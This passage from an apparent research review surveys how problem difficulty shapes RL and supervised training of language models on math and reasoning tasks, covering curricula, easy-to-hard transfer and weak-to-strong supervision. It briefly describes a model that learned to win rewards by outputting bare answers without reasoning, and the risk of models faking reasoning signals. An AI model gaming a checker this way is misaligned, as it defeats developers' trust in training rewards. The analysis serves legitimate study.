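For both Qwen models, training on medium problems worked far better than training on hard ones. Easy problems also gave a clear gain, even though the models had solved them in all eight attempts. One reason is that a model with a 90% pass rate on a problem has a 43% chance of solving it eight times out of eight, so many of the "easy" problems could still produce groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

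Training only on hard, unsolved problems had little effect on average, although the researchers describe it as damaging what the model could already do. The drops in their main table are relative to training on all the problems, which scored 5.8 points higher for the smaller Qwen model and 11.2 higher for the larger. Compared with no training, training on hard problems alone raised the smaller Qwen model's score by about one point and lowered the larger's by less than one. DeepSeek-Math lost 1.6 points, but no training set improved that model.

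The advantage of training on medium problems over training on the full set is also too small to rely on. One of the five benchmarks, the 2024 AIME, has only thirty problems, so each one moves the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. Both Qwen models solved one more AIME problem after training on medium problems than after training on the full set. Without that extra problem, the smaller model would average higher after training on the full set, and the larger model's advantage from medium problems would shrink by more than half.

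A finer comparison shows the benefit running out as successes become rarer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems it had failed on every attempt, while varying how many attempts it got:

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Failed on one attempt | 42.0% |
| Failed on both of two | 39.2% |
| Failed on all of four | 37.7% |
| Failed on all of eight | 35.5% |

Each extra attempt removes more of the problems that the model can sometimes solve. The remaining problems are harder on average, and the gain over the untrained model's 36.1% falls to zero. The problem sets also get smaller, which may explain part of the decline.

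This is consistent with the results of Pikus and colleagues, even though their models had probably also failed all five attempts at many problems in the hardest tenth. Those models trained on grade-school mathematics, and between 30% and 40% of the groups in the hardest GSM8K set contained both correct and incorrect answers during training. The hardest tenth of an easy benchmark can therefore be a good training set, although the unsolved part of a harder benchmark is a poor one for a weaker model.

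### Rewarding the wrong solution

Training on a hard problem can seriously harm a model that reaches the right answer in the wrong way. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* measured the effects of individual problems by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one at a time, using ten from each group. It then tested each resulting model on the 500-problem version of MATH, where Qwen scored 64.0% before this training.

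| Group of the single training problem | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.0% | 68.6% |
| Medium | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| Hard | 48.0% | 71.4% |

The model never earned a reward on three of the ten hard problems, and training on them left the test score within about one point of where it started. By the end of training, the model earned rewards on nearly every attempt at the other seven. Training on four of these raised the test score, and training on the other three lowered it. The harm therefore came from problems the model learned to get marked correct, rather than from those it never solved.

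The hard problem with the best result probably wasn't very hard. The model already solved it 43% of the time at the start of its training run. At that rate, the chance of failing eight attempts in a row is only about 1%, but a large collection of problems will include a few such cases.

In one case where training hurt the model, the training problem asked for an angle in a diagram with parallel lines. One of the model's attempts gave the answer, 40, with no reasoning, and the automatic check rewarded it. Over 58 training steps, the model's average response length fell from 511 tokens to 46. Its score on the 500 MATH problems dropped from 65.0% to 48.4%. The model had learned to answer without reasoning, which happened to work on the training problem but failed on many others.

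Wrong answer keys can cause the same kind of trouble. In one hard problem, Henry takes nine pills a day for fourteen days, and the question asks for the total cost. The correct total is $574, but the listed answer is $41, the cost for one day. The model therefore gets a reward only if it fails to multiply by fourteen.

### Small models and the upper levels of MATH

Small models gained little from hard problems even when easier ones accompanied them. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems from levels 1 to 3, or on problems from all five levels. The easier set took about 45% as many training steps. On a test with problems from every level, the results were:

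| Model size (parameters) | Levels 1–3 | Levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 billion | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The middle model did better on hard test problems when it trained without the hard problems. It scored 29.0% on level 4 and 14.9% on level 5 after the easier training, compared with 24.9% and 12.5% after training on everything. On level 4, the easier training raised the geometry score from 12.0% to 23.2% but made no difference in number theory.

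Since the easier set was also smaller, Yadav and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a random sample of all five levels with the same number of problems. This version did worse than the one trained on the full set, so a shorter training run doesn't explain the benefit of the easier set for this model, the only size on which they ran this control. The differences between the main results are also small enough that repeated runs would be useful.

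Two training details may have made hard problems less useful than they could have been. The group size was four, so a problem with a 10% pass rate had only a 34% chance of producing a group with both correct and incorrect responses, compared with 57% for a group of eight. The reward also included a large penalty for failing to give an answer in the required format. In a group with no correct solutions, a wrong answer in the right format would therefore have a positive advantage if other responses had no readable answer. On problems beyond its ability, the model would mostly learn to put wrong answers in the required format.

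Yadav and colleagues also found that training on GSM8K could work better than training on MATH. On MATH problems with numerical answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% after GSM8K training and about 39% after either kind of MATH training. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.1%, compared with 50% to 51%. But the GSM8K runs used a learning rate about three times as high and went through the data twice instead of once, so the easier problems may not explain the higher scores.

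They call the limit a "capacity boundary", meaning that small models can't represent the reasoning that hard problems require. They expect the trend to reverse for models with 70 billion parameters or more. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that a larger model solves more of the level 4 and 5 problems before training and so gets more mixed groups from them. If that is the main cause, a stronger small model should also benefit from those problems, and a large model should stop benefiting once the problems are hard enough.

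### Moving to harder problems in stages

A problem's difficulty changes during training, so a set that is too hard at the start may be useful later. Li and colleagues tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems while Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on the whole benchmark. The average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%. Of the problems that began with a pass rate between 37.5% and 62.5%, only 21% were still in that range at the end. Most of the problems in the range at the end had started outside it.

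Li and colleagues therefore kept re-estimating difficulty during training and moved the model through five overlapping ranges, from problems it solved five to seven times out of eight down to those it solved one to three times. The model moved on when it stopped improving on a separate set of problems from the current range. They ran each method three times, with these average scores on the GSM8K test:

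| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| All problems, no selection | 64.4% |
| Medium problems throughout (3–5 of 8 correct) | 64.5% |
| Fixed order from easiest to hardest | 65.2% |
| Stages, up to moderately hard problems (2–4 of 8) | 65.9% |
| Stages, after 100 more updates on harder problems (1–3 of 8) | 64.1% |

Moving up to moderately hard problems beat staying with medium ones in all three runs, by an average of 1.4 points, or about 19 of the 1,319 test questions. If anything, the comparison was unfair to the staged method, because Li and colleagues report the best test score at any point in training for the first three methods in the table, but chose the staged model without looking at its test scores.

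The staged method's lead over a fixed easiest-to-hardest order was smaller, averaging 0.7 points and less than half a point in two of the three runs. Re-estimating difficulty during training may therefore add little to an ordering made at the start, even though many of the original estimates go out of date.

Test scores fell by 1.3 to 2.2 points when the model went on to the hardest range, again in all three runs. Li and colleagues conclude that training can progress too far in difficulty. But their monitoring data suggest that in two of the runs, the model may have got worse because it trained for too long on a narrow selection of problems, whatever their difficulty. In every run, they had continued training on the moderately hard range for 100 updates after the best point, before returning to the earlier version of the model. During those extra updates, accuracy on the range's monitoring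 problems fell by 9 and 12 points in the two runs, more than it later fell on the hardest range's own monitoring problems. The third run fits Li and colleagues' conclusion better, because accuracy fell by only half a point on the moderately hard range but by 6 points on the hardest.

A better test would start both runs from the same best version of the model and compare 100 more updates on moderately hard problems with 100 on the hardest range. Repeating the experiment with other models and benchmarks would also help, because even the best method scored only 4.5 points higher than the untrained model.

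### Making unsolved problems useful

The simplest way to learn from a problem with a very low pass rate is to sample more solutions. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight solutions has an 8% chance of including a correct one. With 128 solutions the chance is 72%, but this takes sixteen times as much sampling. Whether a problem is too hard to learn from therefore depends partly on how much compute the developer is willing to use.

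Another approach is to turn the problem into an easier one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* took a problem that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had failed eight times, replaced one of its numbers with an unknown, and supplied the original answer. In the GSM8K problem about Scottish castles, for example, the new version would give the number of unmanned ruins as 44, and the model would have to find the total number of castles. A problem with several numbers produces several new problems.

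After training on the rewritten problems, the model averaged 36.9% across the five benchmarks, about five points higher than after training on the original hard problems and close to the result of training on all of MATH. The paper's own comparison is less reliable because the scores it lists for the original hard problems are identical to those of the untrained model in another table. Rewriting also produced a larger training set, so some of the gain may have come from the extra examples.

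The researchers also tried to get a training signal from groups in which every solution had the same mark. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into separate features that are easier to interpret, to find features associated with reasoning. In these groups, they rewarded solutions in which those features were more active. This method, which also changed how much weight GRPO gave to different parts of a solution, averaged 38.4%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training on all the problems. Most of that lead came from solving two more AIME problems. Rewarding signs of reasoning when no solution is correct is also risky, because the model could learn to produce those signs without reasoning any better.

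Other methods give the model help during training. Scaf-GRPO offers guidance on problems where the model earns no reward, and QuestA adds material to the question, such as part of a worked solution. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will solve the whole problem in only 0.6% of attempts, and about 5% of groups of eight will contain both correct and incorrect attempts. If the question includes the first seven steps, the model has only three left, so its pass rate rises to about 22% and 86% of groups will contain both.

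The model still has to learn the early steps, so a developer would need to reduce the help as training goes on or rely on the practice carrying over to the full problem. Working backwards also requires the correct answer to the original problem, and taking hints from a solution requires that a person or a stronger model has already solved the problem.

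## Does reinforcement learning on easy problems help with harder ones?

Reinforcement learning on easy problems usually improves a model's performance on slightly harder ones. How far the gain extends beyond that depends on the task. In some experiments, models trained on short problems learned to solve problems about three times as long, while in others, scores on the hardest problems barely changed.

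### Gains that shrink as problems get harder

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated mathematics problems from 40 templates. Each template has a complexity setting, so its easy and hard problems need the same method. In one template, the solver counts the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular polygon, and the problem gets harder as the polygon gains sides. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 1,000 problems from complexity levels 1 and 2, then tested it on level 3.

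The results varied widely by subject. Zebra Logic puzzles ask the solver to match people to their houses, pets and so on from a list of clues. Accuracy on these puzzles rose by 61 points on the trained levels and by 53 points on level 3. In geometry, it rose by 31 points on the trained levels but by only 8 points on level 3.

Sun and colleagues also tested level 5 on one arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised the level 3 score from 6% to 10% but left the level 5 score at 3%. They conclude that gains from easy problems level off as difficulty increases. But adding levels 3 and 4 to the training set didn't raise the level 5 score either, so the failure isn't specific to easy training. They didn't train a model on level 5 itself, so it's unclear whether any training set of this size would have worked.

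Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, found a similar pattern in theoretical physics. They trained a version of DeepSeek-R1 with seven billion parameters on about 1,000 easy problems. The model had to write its final formula as a short computer program, which an automatic check compared with a reference solution. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on correct solutions that a larger model had written for the easy problems. These are the scores on 80 new problems at each difficulty:

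| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 26.7% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on easy problems | 54.1% | 43.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on easy problems | 58.4% | 45.4% | 0.5% |

Reinforcement learning on easy problems improved scores slightly more on medium problems than on easy ones. On medium problems, fine-tuning on easy problems even worked better than fine-tuning on medium ones, which gave a score of 40.0%. The gain from easy training was about 140% of the gain from medium training, though this compares single training runs.

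Results were different on the hard problems, where a score of 1.2% is equivalent to always solving one of the 80 problems and never solving the others. Scores were low partly because Woodward and colleagues gave each hard problem two to five questions and little guidance, while each easy or medium problem has one question and some guidance. Suppose a problem has three independent questions and counts as solved only if all three answers are right. A model that answers each question correctly 27% of the time would solve 2% of such problems, and raising its accuracy per question to 43% would let it solve 8%. The actual scores are lower, so the individual questions were probably harder too.

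Fine-tuning on hard problems also left the hard score near zero, so easy training data wasn't the main obstacle here either. Woodward and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning on the hard set.

They also classified the mistakes in failed attempts at the 20 problems where the model improved most. After reinforcement learning, major factual errors, such as misremembered physics or a misread question, fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per failed attempt, while mathematical errors stayed about as frequent. This may help explain why the gains reached medium problems but not hard ones, since correct facts are useful at any difficulty but long derivations also need reliable algebra.

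### Gains that reach much longer problems

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, got much wider transfer with arithmetic word problems. In each problem, the text gives one character's number of objects and then relates each new character's number to the previous one's. The solver has to work along the chain to the last character. They trained models with GRPO on problems of one to five steps and tested them on problems of up to 18 steps:

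| Model | Training | 5 steps | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 39% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1–5 steps | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 75% | 62% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1–5 steps | 98% | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 66% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1–5 steps | 80% | 53% | 28% |

Mordig and colleagues take the lower scores on longer problems as a sign that models struggle to learn the underlying rules. But some decline is inevitable, because a longer problem gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If the larger Llama model made mistakes at a constant rate per step, its 98% on five-step problems would imply about 94% on fifteen-step ones. It scored 87% on problems of 11 to 18 steps, which isn't far below that. The same calculation gives 73% for the smaller Llama model, which scored only 27%. The larger model seems to have learned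 a procedure that mostly works on longer problems too, while the smaller model's procedure often failed on them.

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions was less reliable. On two of the three tasks, it sometimes lowered scores on the harder problems below the zero-shot baseline.

### Why training needs some simple examples

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of how short problems can teach a model to solve long ones. In the paper's task, the model is given a starting point and a shuffled list of links, such as "A leads to F", that form two separate chains. It has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. The model writes down one point at a time, stops when it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward if that end is the right one, whatever route it took. A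 problem is simple if the starting point is close to the end of its chain.

At first, the model has a slight tendency to follow the links forwards, but it sometimes moves backwards or jumps to another part of the chains. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. On a long chain it almost always jumps, so it earns a reward about half the time, no matter how good its other steps are.

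A hypothetical example shows how little the model can learn from such rewards. Suppose it jumps on 30% of its steps and moves forward on the rest. With two steps to go, it has a 49% chance of never jumping, in which case it reaches the right end. If it does jump, it still reaches the right end half the time, so its overall success rate is 74.5%. Cutting the jump rate to 29% would raise that to 75.2%. With 30 steps to go, the same cut would raise the success rate only from 50.0011% to 50.0017%.

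No realistic number of attempts would be enough to detect a difference that small. Yet at a 50% success rate, nearly every GRPO group would contain both right and wrong answers. That isn't always enough for learning, because the model may reach the right answers without good reasoning.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that the time needed to learn grows exponentially with the length of the chains if every training problem is long, but only polynomially if enough of the problems are short. In the second case, the model learns to follow the link from its current point, which works equally well anywhere on a chain. In one experiment with chains of 12 points, a small model trained on problems of at most four steps solved every test problem, including those of 11 steps.

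The proof covers only a transformer with one layer and simplified attention, so they also tested ordinary language models. They gave each model a shuffled list of equations linking 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1, and asked for the value of one of them. The difficulty was the number of steps in the longest chain of equations leading to the answer. They trained with GRPO and tested on problems with 14 steps:

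| Steps in the training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing gives 50%, so models that trained only on the hardest problems learned almost nothing. Models that never saw a problem of more than nine steps did nearly as well as those that trained on the full range. Variety in difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because when Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen on three levels of difficulty, it scored 96.8% if the levels included simpler problems and 52.9% if all three were hard.

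Training only on very simple problems also failed, according to a footnote that gives no scores and doesn't establish the cause. The model may soon master such problems and stop learning from them. It may also not need a general method for a problem with one or two steps, because it can find the relevant equation and read off the answer. In a longer problem, it has to trace the chain back to a known value and then calculate forwards. The small model in the earlier experiment had no such shortcut, because its task consisted almost entirely of moving along links.

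"Simple" is also relative to what the model can already do. In another experiment, Ran-Milo and colleagues used a small model whose pretraining included worked solutions with up to ten operations. They added intermediate problems, the simplest of which had ten operations, to its reinforcement learning. This raised the share of 20-operation problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts from 43% to 85%.

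### When easy problems get in the way

Adding easy problems can also make a model worse at the hard ones in its training set. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected 256 contest-style mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They trained the model either on these alone or on these plus easier problems that it solved about 30% of the time. With the easier problems included, the model improved faster on the hard ones at first but levelled off at a lower score than when it trained on the hard ones alone.

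The table gives the share of single attempts that were correct after training. The training set contained no problems from the AIME contest or from HMMT, a student tournament run by Harvard and MIT.

| Training problems | The 256 hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard only | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
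| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

The first column of scores measures how well the model learned its own training problems. Adding easy problems to the training set helped a good deal on new problems, even on HMMT, which is usually the harder contest. So the experiment shows that easy problems can interfere with learning particular hard problems, but it doesn't show that they harm easy-to-hard generalization. The most direct check would be a test on new problems as hard as the 256, which the experiment didn't include.

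Some of the drop may come from less practice on hard problems, which made up only about a fifth of the training set once 1,000 easy ones were added. The model also kept more of its ability than the 2.2% suggests. The share of hard problems it could solve at least once in 16 attempts fell from 33% to 25%, so it could still solve many of them, but much less reliably.

Qu and colleagues attribute the problem to "ray interference", a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards. To isolate this effect, they compared training on a single hard problem with training on that problem plus an easy one on an unrelated topic. On the hard problem alone, the model often earned no reward until it happened to find a correct solution, after which it improved quickly. With the easy problem added, the model soon mastered the easy one but took much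 longer to learn the hard one. The easy problem produced rewards from the start, so the early changes to the model's weights mostly improved its performance on that problem.

Qu and colleagues then replaced the unrelated problem with one that the model initially solved about as often, but whose wording was similar to the hard problem's. This reduced the interference. It is less clear whether the easy problem became useful, because they give conflicting accounts. They write in the main text that the related problem slightly speeds up learning of the hard one, but in a figure caption they describe learning with the related problem as much slower than training on the hard problem alone. We also can't tell from a single pair of problems how common the effect is.

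How closely the easy and hard problems were related helps explain why this study's results differ from those of the work on chains. Ran-Milo and colleagues' simple examples were shorter versions of the hard problems, so any improvement on them also helped with the hard ones, but two contest problems may share little beyond basic algebra. Ran-Milo and colleagues' hard-only training also failed for a different reason: the answers were 0 or 1, so about half of the bad solutions earned a reward too. Qu and colleagues' model rarely found the right answer, but the answers were hard to guess, so the solutions that reached them were probably worth learning from.

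Qu and colleagues' own remedy was to make each hard problem easier by adding the opening of a human-written solution. They used the shortest opening that let the model succeed at least once, and trained on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. When they also included the 1,000 easy problems, the model solved the hard ones without help in 14.0% of attempts, compared with 2.2% before. Its HMMT score rose from 37.0% to 40.5%.

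### Models that label their own harder problems

A model that can solve problems slightly harder than its training examples can then train on its own answers to those problems. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) applied this idea to arithmetic, mazes and string manipulation. The model first learned from easy problems. In each later round, it answered slightly harder ones and trained on those answers as well. It eventually solved problems far harder than the original examples without any human labels for them. Pretrained models progressed faster.

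This is supervised training on the model's own answers, so no automatic check removes the wrong ones. If the model trains on wrong answers, it makes more mistakes in the next round, which the researchers call an "error avalanche". For example, if the share of wrong answers doubled each round, 1% would become 32% after five rounds. To prevent this, the researchers filtered the answers by length and majority vote, and increased the difficulty on a carefully chosen schedule.

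The method depends on increasing difficulty in small steps. An arithmetic problem can always get one digit longer, but it is much less clear what the next small step would be after a set of physics problems. Majority voting also removes only mistakes that vary between answers, so if the model makes the same mistake every time, the vote selects the wrong answer.

### Whether the order matters

A mathematical result from outside reinforcement learning suggests that easy examples don't always have to come first to help a model learn hard ones. It concerns another artificial task, *k*-fold composition, in which the model has to alternate *k* reorderings given in the question with *k* hidden ones that it must learn. If all the training examples have long chains, a broad class of learning methods needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with *k*. But a transformer can learn the task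 efficiently if the data also include shorter chains, whether these come first or are mixed in with the longer ones.

Mordig and colleagues compared training on problems in random order with four schedules, two that began with easy problems and two that began with hard ones, keeping the number of training updates the same. They found no consistent benefit from any schedule, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. On chains of 11 to 18 steps, the larger Llama model scored 87% with both random and easy-to-hard order, while the smaller one scored 27% with random order and 28% with easy-to-hard order.

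They set their schedules in advance, used models with at most nine billion parameters, and compared only the final scores. An easy-to-hard order might still speed up learning, or help if it adapted to the model's progress. Their models could already solve some problems at most of the training levels, so the models didn't need easy problems first to start earning rewards.

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, studied tasks where that was often not the case. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. In Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target. They divided the problems in these tasks and in MATH into four groups, from trivial to hard, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO. Their method, E2H Reasoner, gradually shifts the mix from trivial problems to hard ones. They tried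 three settings of its main version, which differ in how fast the mix changes and how widely it spreads across the groups. The scores are for hard test problems:

| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| Hard problems only | 0.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| All four groups, random order | 21.1% or 26.3% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| Fixed order, one group at a time | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
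| Gradual shift, best setting | 32.9% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Gradual shift, worst setting | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

Including easier problems made a large difference on Blocksworld. The model couldn't solve any hard problems before training and learned nothing from them alone. Its score on hard problems stayed at zero when it trained on a mix of easy, medium and hard problems, and rose only when the mix also included trivial ones.

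The evidence for ordering is weaker. Parashar and colleagues report the best of three settings for each task, and the best setting differed between Blocksworld and Countdown. The three settings averaged 15% on Blocksworld, worse than random order, and 26% on Countdown, better than random order. The paper also gives two scores for random order on Blocksworld, in different tables. These differ by about five points, nearly as much as the gap between the higher score and the best schedule.

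The schedules that did badly on Blocksworld kept the model on easier problems for too long or moved through the difficulty groups too rigidly. Parashar and colleagues attribute the poor results to overfitting, in which the model learns short answers that work on trivial problems and then fails to reason through harder ones. The best schedule moved on quickly and kept a wide mix of difficulties throughout, so it resembled random order more than a strict curriculum does. On MATH, where the model could already solve some hard problems, the choice of schedule changed the score on hard problems by only about two points.

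### Where the gains stop

Reinforcement learning on easy problems helps most with harder problems that need more steps of the same procedure. Sun and colleagues also tested two other kinds of difficulty. For the first, they trained a model on two skills separately, then tested it on problems that needed both. For example, a model might practise finding common divisors of whole numbers and solving polynomial equations, then have to find the common divisor of two polynomials. The models usually improved a great deal on each skill but little on problems that combined them.

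For the other, they designed test problems on which the familiar method fails or takes far too long, so that the model has to find a different one. Scores on these problems stayed near zero in most families after training. In a family about matrices, the model had done unusually well on such problems before reinforcement learning, which then lowered its scores. Practice with one method had apparently made the model less likely to try another.

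A low starting score on hard problems is a less reliable sign that training on easy ones won't help. Mordig and colleagues also used problems that require adding up a list of quantities. Before training, the smaller Llama model solved none of the problems with 16 or more quantities. After training on lists of up to ten, it solved 53% of them. Longer lists need more of the same addition, so the initial score of zero didn't mean the model lacked a necessary skill. The starting score was also close to zero on Woodward and colleagues' hard physics problems, but these required the model to manage several questions with little guidance, which it couldn't practise on the easy problems.

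Qu and colleagues tested the importance of shared steps by changing their instructions. Normally, a model that received the opening of a solution could go back over it. When they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to that opening, it did better on problems where it was given the opening and worse on the same problems without it. Repeating the early steps had apparently given the model practice it needed for solving problems from the beginning.

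## Can easy supervision stand in when nobody can label the hard problems?

Easy supervision can partly replace labels on hard problems, at least in mathematics and programming. Models trained only on easy problems to judge solutions could help pick out correct solutions to hard ones. Using these models to train another model improved its scores mostly on easy problems. In all of these experiments, the researchers still needed hard problems with known answers to mark the results.

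### Labels that no budget can buy

The earlier comparisons of price and labelling errors apply only if a developer can get hard labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where that fails. An AI system more capable than any person writes a million lines of very complicated code, and people need to judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, and whether the system answers questions about it honestly. Paying more reviewers won't produce reliable labels if none of them can understand the program.

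The developer can still ask people to label the hard work and accept their mistakes, or have them label only easier work they can judge reliably. Each approach has a different problem. Suppose reviewers judge short programs well but always miss a certain security hole in long ones. If they label long programs, they will mark that hole as acceptable, and a model can learn to do the same. If they label only short programs, their labels will be correct, but the model will have to work out for itself what makes a long program unsafe.

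Burns and colleagues at OpenAI mainly studied the first approach, which they call weak-to-strong generalization. In place of human reviewers, they used a small model fine-tuned on correct labels. It labeled new examples, and they trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They then took the gap between the small model's score and the score the larger model reaches with correct labels, and measured how much of it the larger model recovered. If the small model scores 60%, the larger one 70%, and the larger one with correct labels 80%, it has recovered half the gap.

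When a model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled examples for GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels, across 22 standard language tasks. An extra training term that reinforced GPT-4's own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred, a task closer to how developers train AI assistants today.

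Burns and colleagues also tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels the small model was most confident about. This trades unreliable labels on all the examples for more reliable labels on easier ones. It helped only when the small model's labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, and stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. At that point, the larger model apparently gained as much from the variety of the full set as from the more accurate labels on easier examples.

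### Correct labels on easy chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard generalization directly, using correct labels throughout. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates puzzles and players on the same Elo scale. A player has an even chance of solving a puzzle at their own rating, while someone rated 1200 would solve a puzzle rated 2000 only about 1% of the time.

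Each easy training set contained only puzzles rated at or below a cut-off, which ranged from 800 to 1300. The sets had 50,000 puzzles each, except the easiest, which had 25,000. The hard test puzzles were rated 2000 or more. Fine-tuning on easy puzzles raised the models' average score across puzzles of all ratings, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, the fine-tuned models did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. The Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) was therefore about zero on these puzzles, assuming that training on hard puzzles would have helped.

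This result is much worse than the one Hase and colleagues got with science questions. One possible reason is that training on tens of thousands of easy puzzles taught the models to look for the kinds of moves that solve them. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of difficulty for the models, because they describe how hard the whole sequence of moves is for people, while the models had to find only the first move.

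Results on the language tasks were more encouraging. Burns and colleagues rated each example's difficulty by the smallest model that got it right along with every larger model. They then trained models on equal numbers of correctly labelled examples below different difficulty cut-offs. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, but large models trained on easy examples often did well too.

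In a third, preliminary test, GPT-4 compared pairs of examples and chose the easier one. Training on the examples it rated easiest transferred very well. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even when the extra text made them easier for small models. If its ratings were often wrong, the "easy" set would have included some hard examples, making the transfer look better than it was.

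### Writing solutions after easy training

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested reliable labels on easy problems more fully in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. A model could learn from worked solutions and final answers for the easy problems, but it got only the questions for the hard ones, as it would with unsolved scientific problems.

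They first measured how much a model loses by learning to write solutions from easy problems alone. They fine-tuned two sizes of Llemma, an open model for mathematics, on solutions from two collections. GPT-4 had written the solutions in PRM800K, and ChatGPT had written those in MetaMath. These are the scores on 500 test problems from all five levels:

| Llemma model | Solutions | Trained on levels 1–5 | Trained on levels 1–3 |
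|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | PRM800K | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | MetaMath | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| 34 billion parameters | PRM800K | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| 34 billion parameters | MetaMath | 35.4% | 32.2% |

Leaving out the hard problems lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.2 points, and the drop was larger with MetaMath than with PRM800K. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models learned how to solve problems from MetaMath's better solutions, but may have learned mostly the format from PRM800K's.

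Sun and colleagues also report the smaller model's scores on the hard test problems alone. With MetaMath, the model solved 14.9% of the hard test problems after training on easy problems, 15.3% after training on hard ones, and 13.7% after training on both. With PRM800K, the scores were 12.2%, 13.0% and 9.9%. The test had 262 hard problems, so the difference between easy and hard training was one or two problems, and the model failed at least 84% of them whatever it trained on. Sun and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty generalizing in both directions, but these figures don't show that easy training was any worse than hard training on hard problems.

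### Judging solutions instead of writing them

Recognizing a correct solution is often easier than producing one. Sun and colleagues therefore expected a model that judges solutions to generalize better from easy problems than a model that writes them. They trained reward models, which score solutions, on levels 1 to 3 and used them to choose among solutions to harder problems.

An outcome reward model learns from whether a solution reached the right final answer. Sun and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each easy problem, marked each one by its answer, and trained the model to predict the mark. A process reward model learns from a mark on every step, so it can identify where a solution goes wrong. Human annotators had marked the steps in PRM800K. For MetaMath, an automatic method estimated how good each step was by completing the solution from that step several times and checking the answers.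 Sun and colleagues also trained a combined model on both kinds of data.

A process reward model estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct, and multiplying these probabilities gives the solution's score. One doubtful step is enough to make the score low. For example, step probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of about 0.16.

The researchers then used these scores in weighted voting. In ordinary majority voting, the model solves a problem many times and the most common answer wins. In weighted voting, each solution counts in proportion to its score. In one level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel along a hallway at the same speed, and the model has to find the hallway's length in metres. The correct answer is 10, but many of the sampled solutions ignored the difference between hours and seconds and got 36:

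| Answer | Solutions | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (wrong) | 139 | 11.3 |
| 10 (correct) | 99 | 23.7 |

Majority voting picks 36, while weighted voting picks 10. The reward model was trained only on easier problems, yet it scored the correct solutions about three times as high, on average, as the wrong ones.

Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the full test. Some of that came from the number of attempts, since majority voting using PRM800K solutions to easy problems had already raised the model's score from 24.8% with one attempt to 46.0% with 256.

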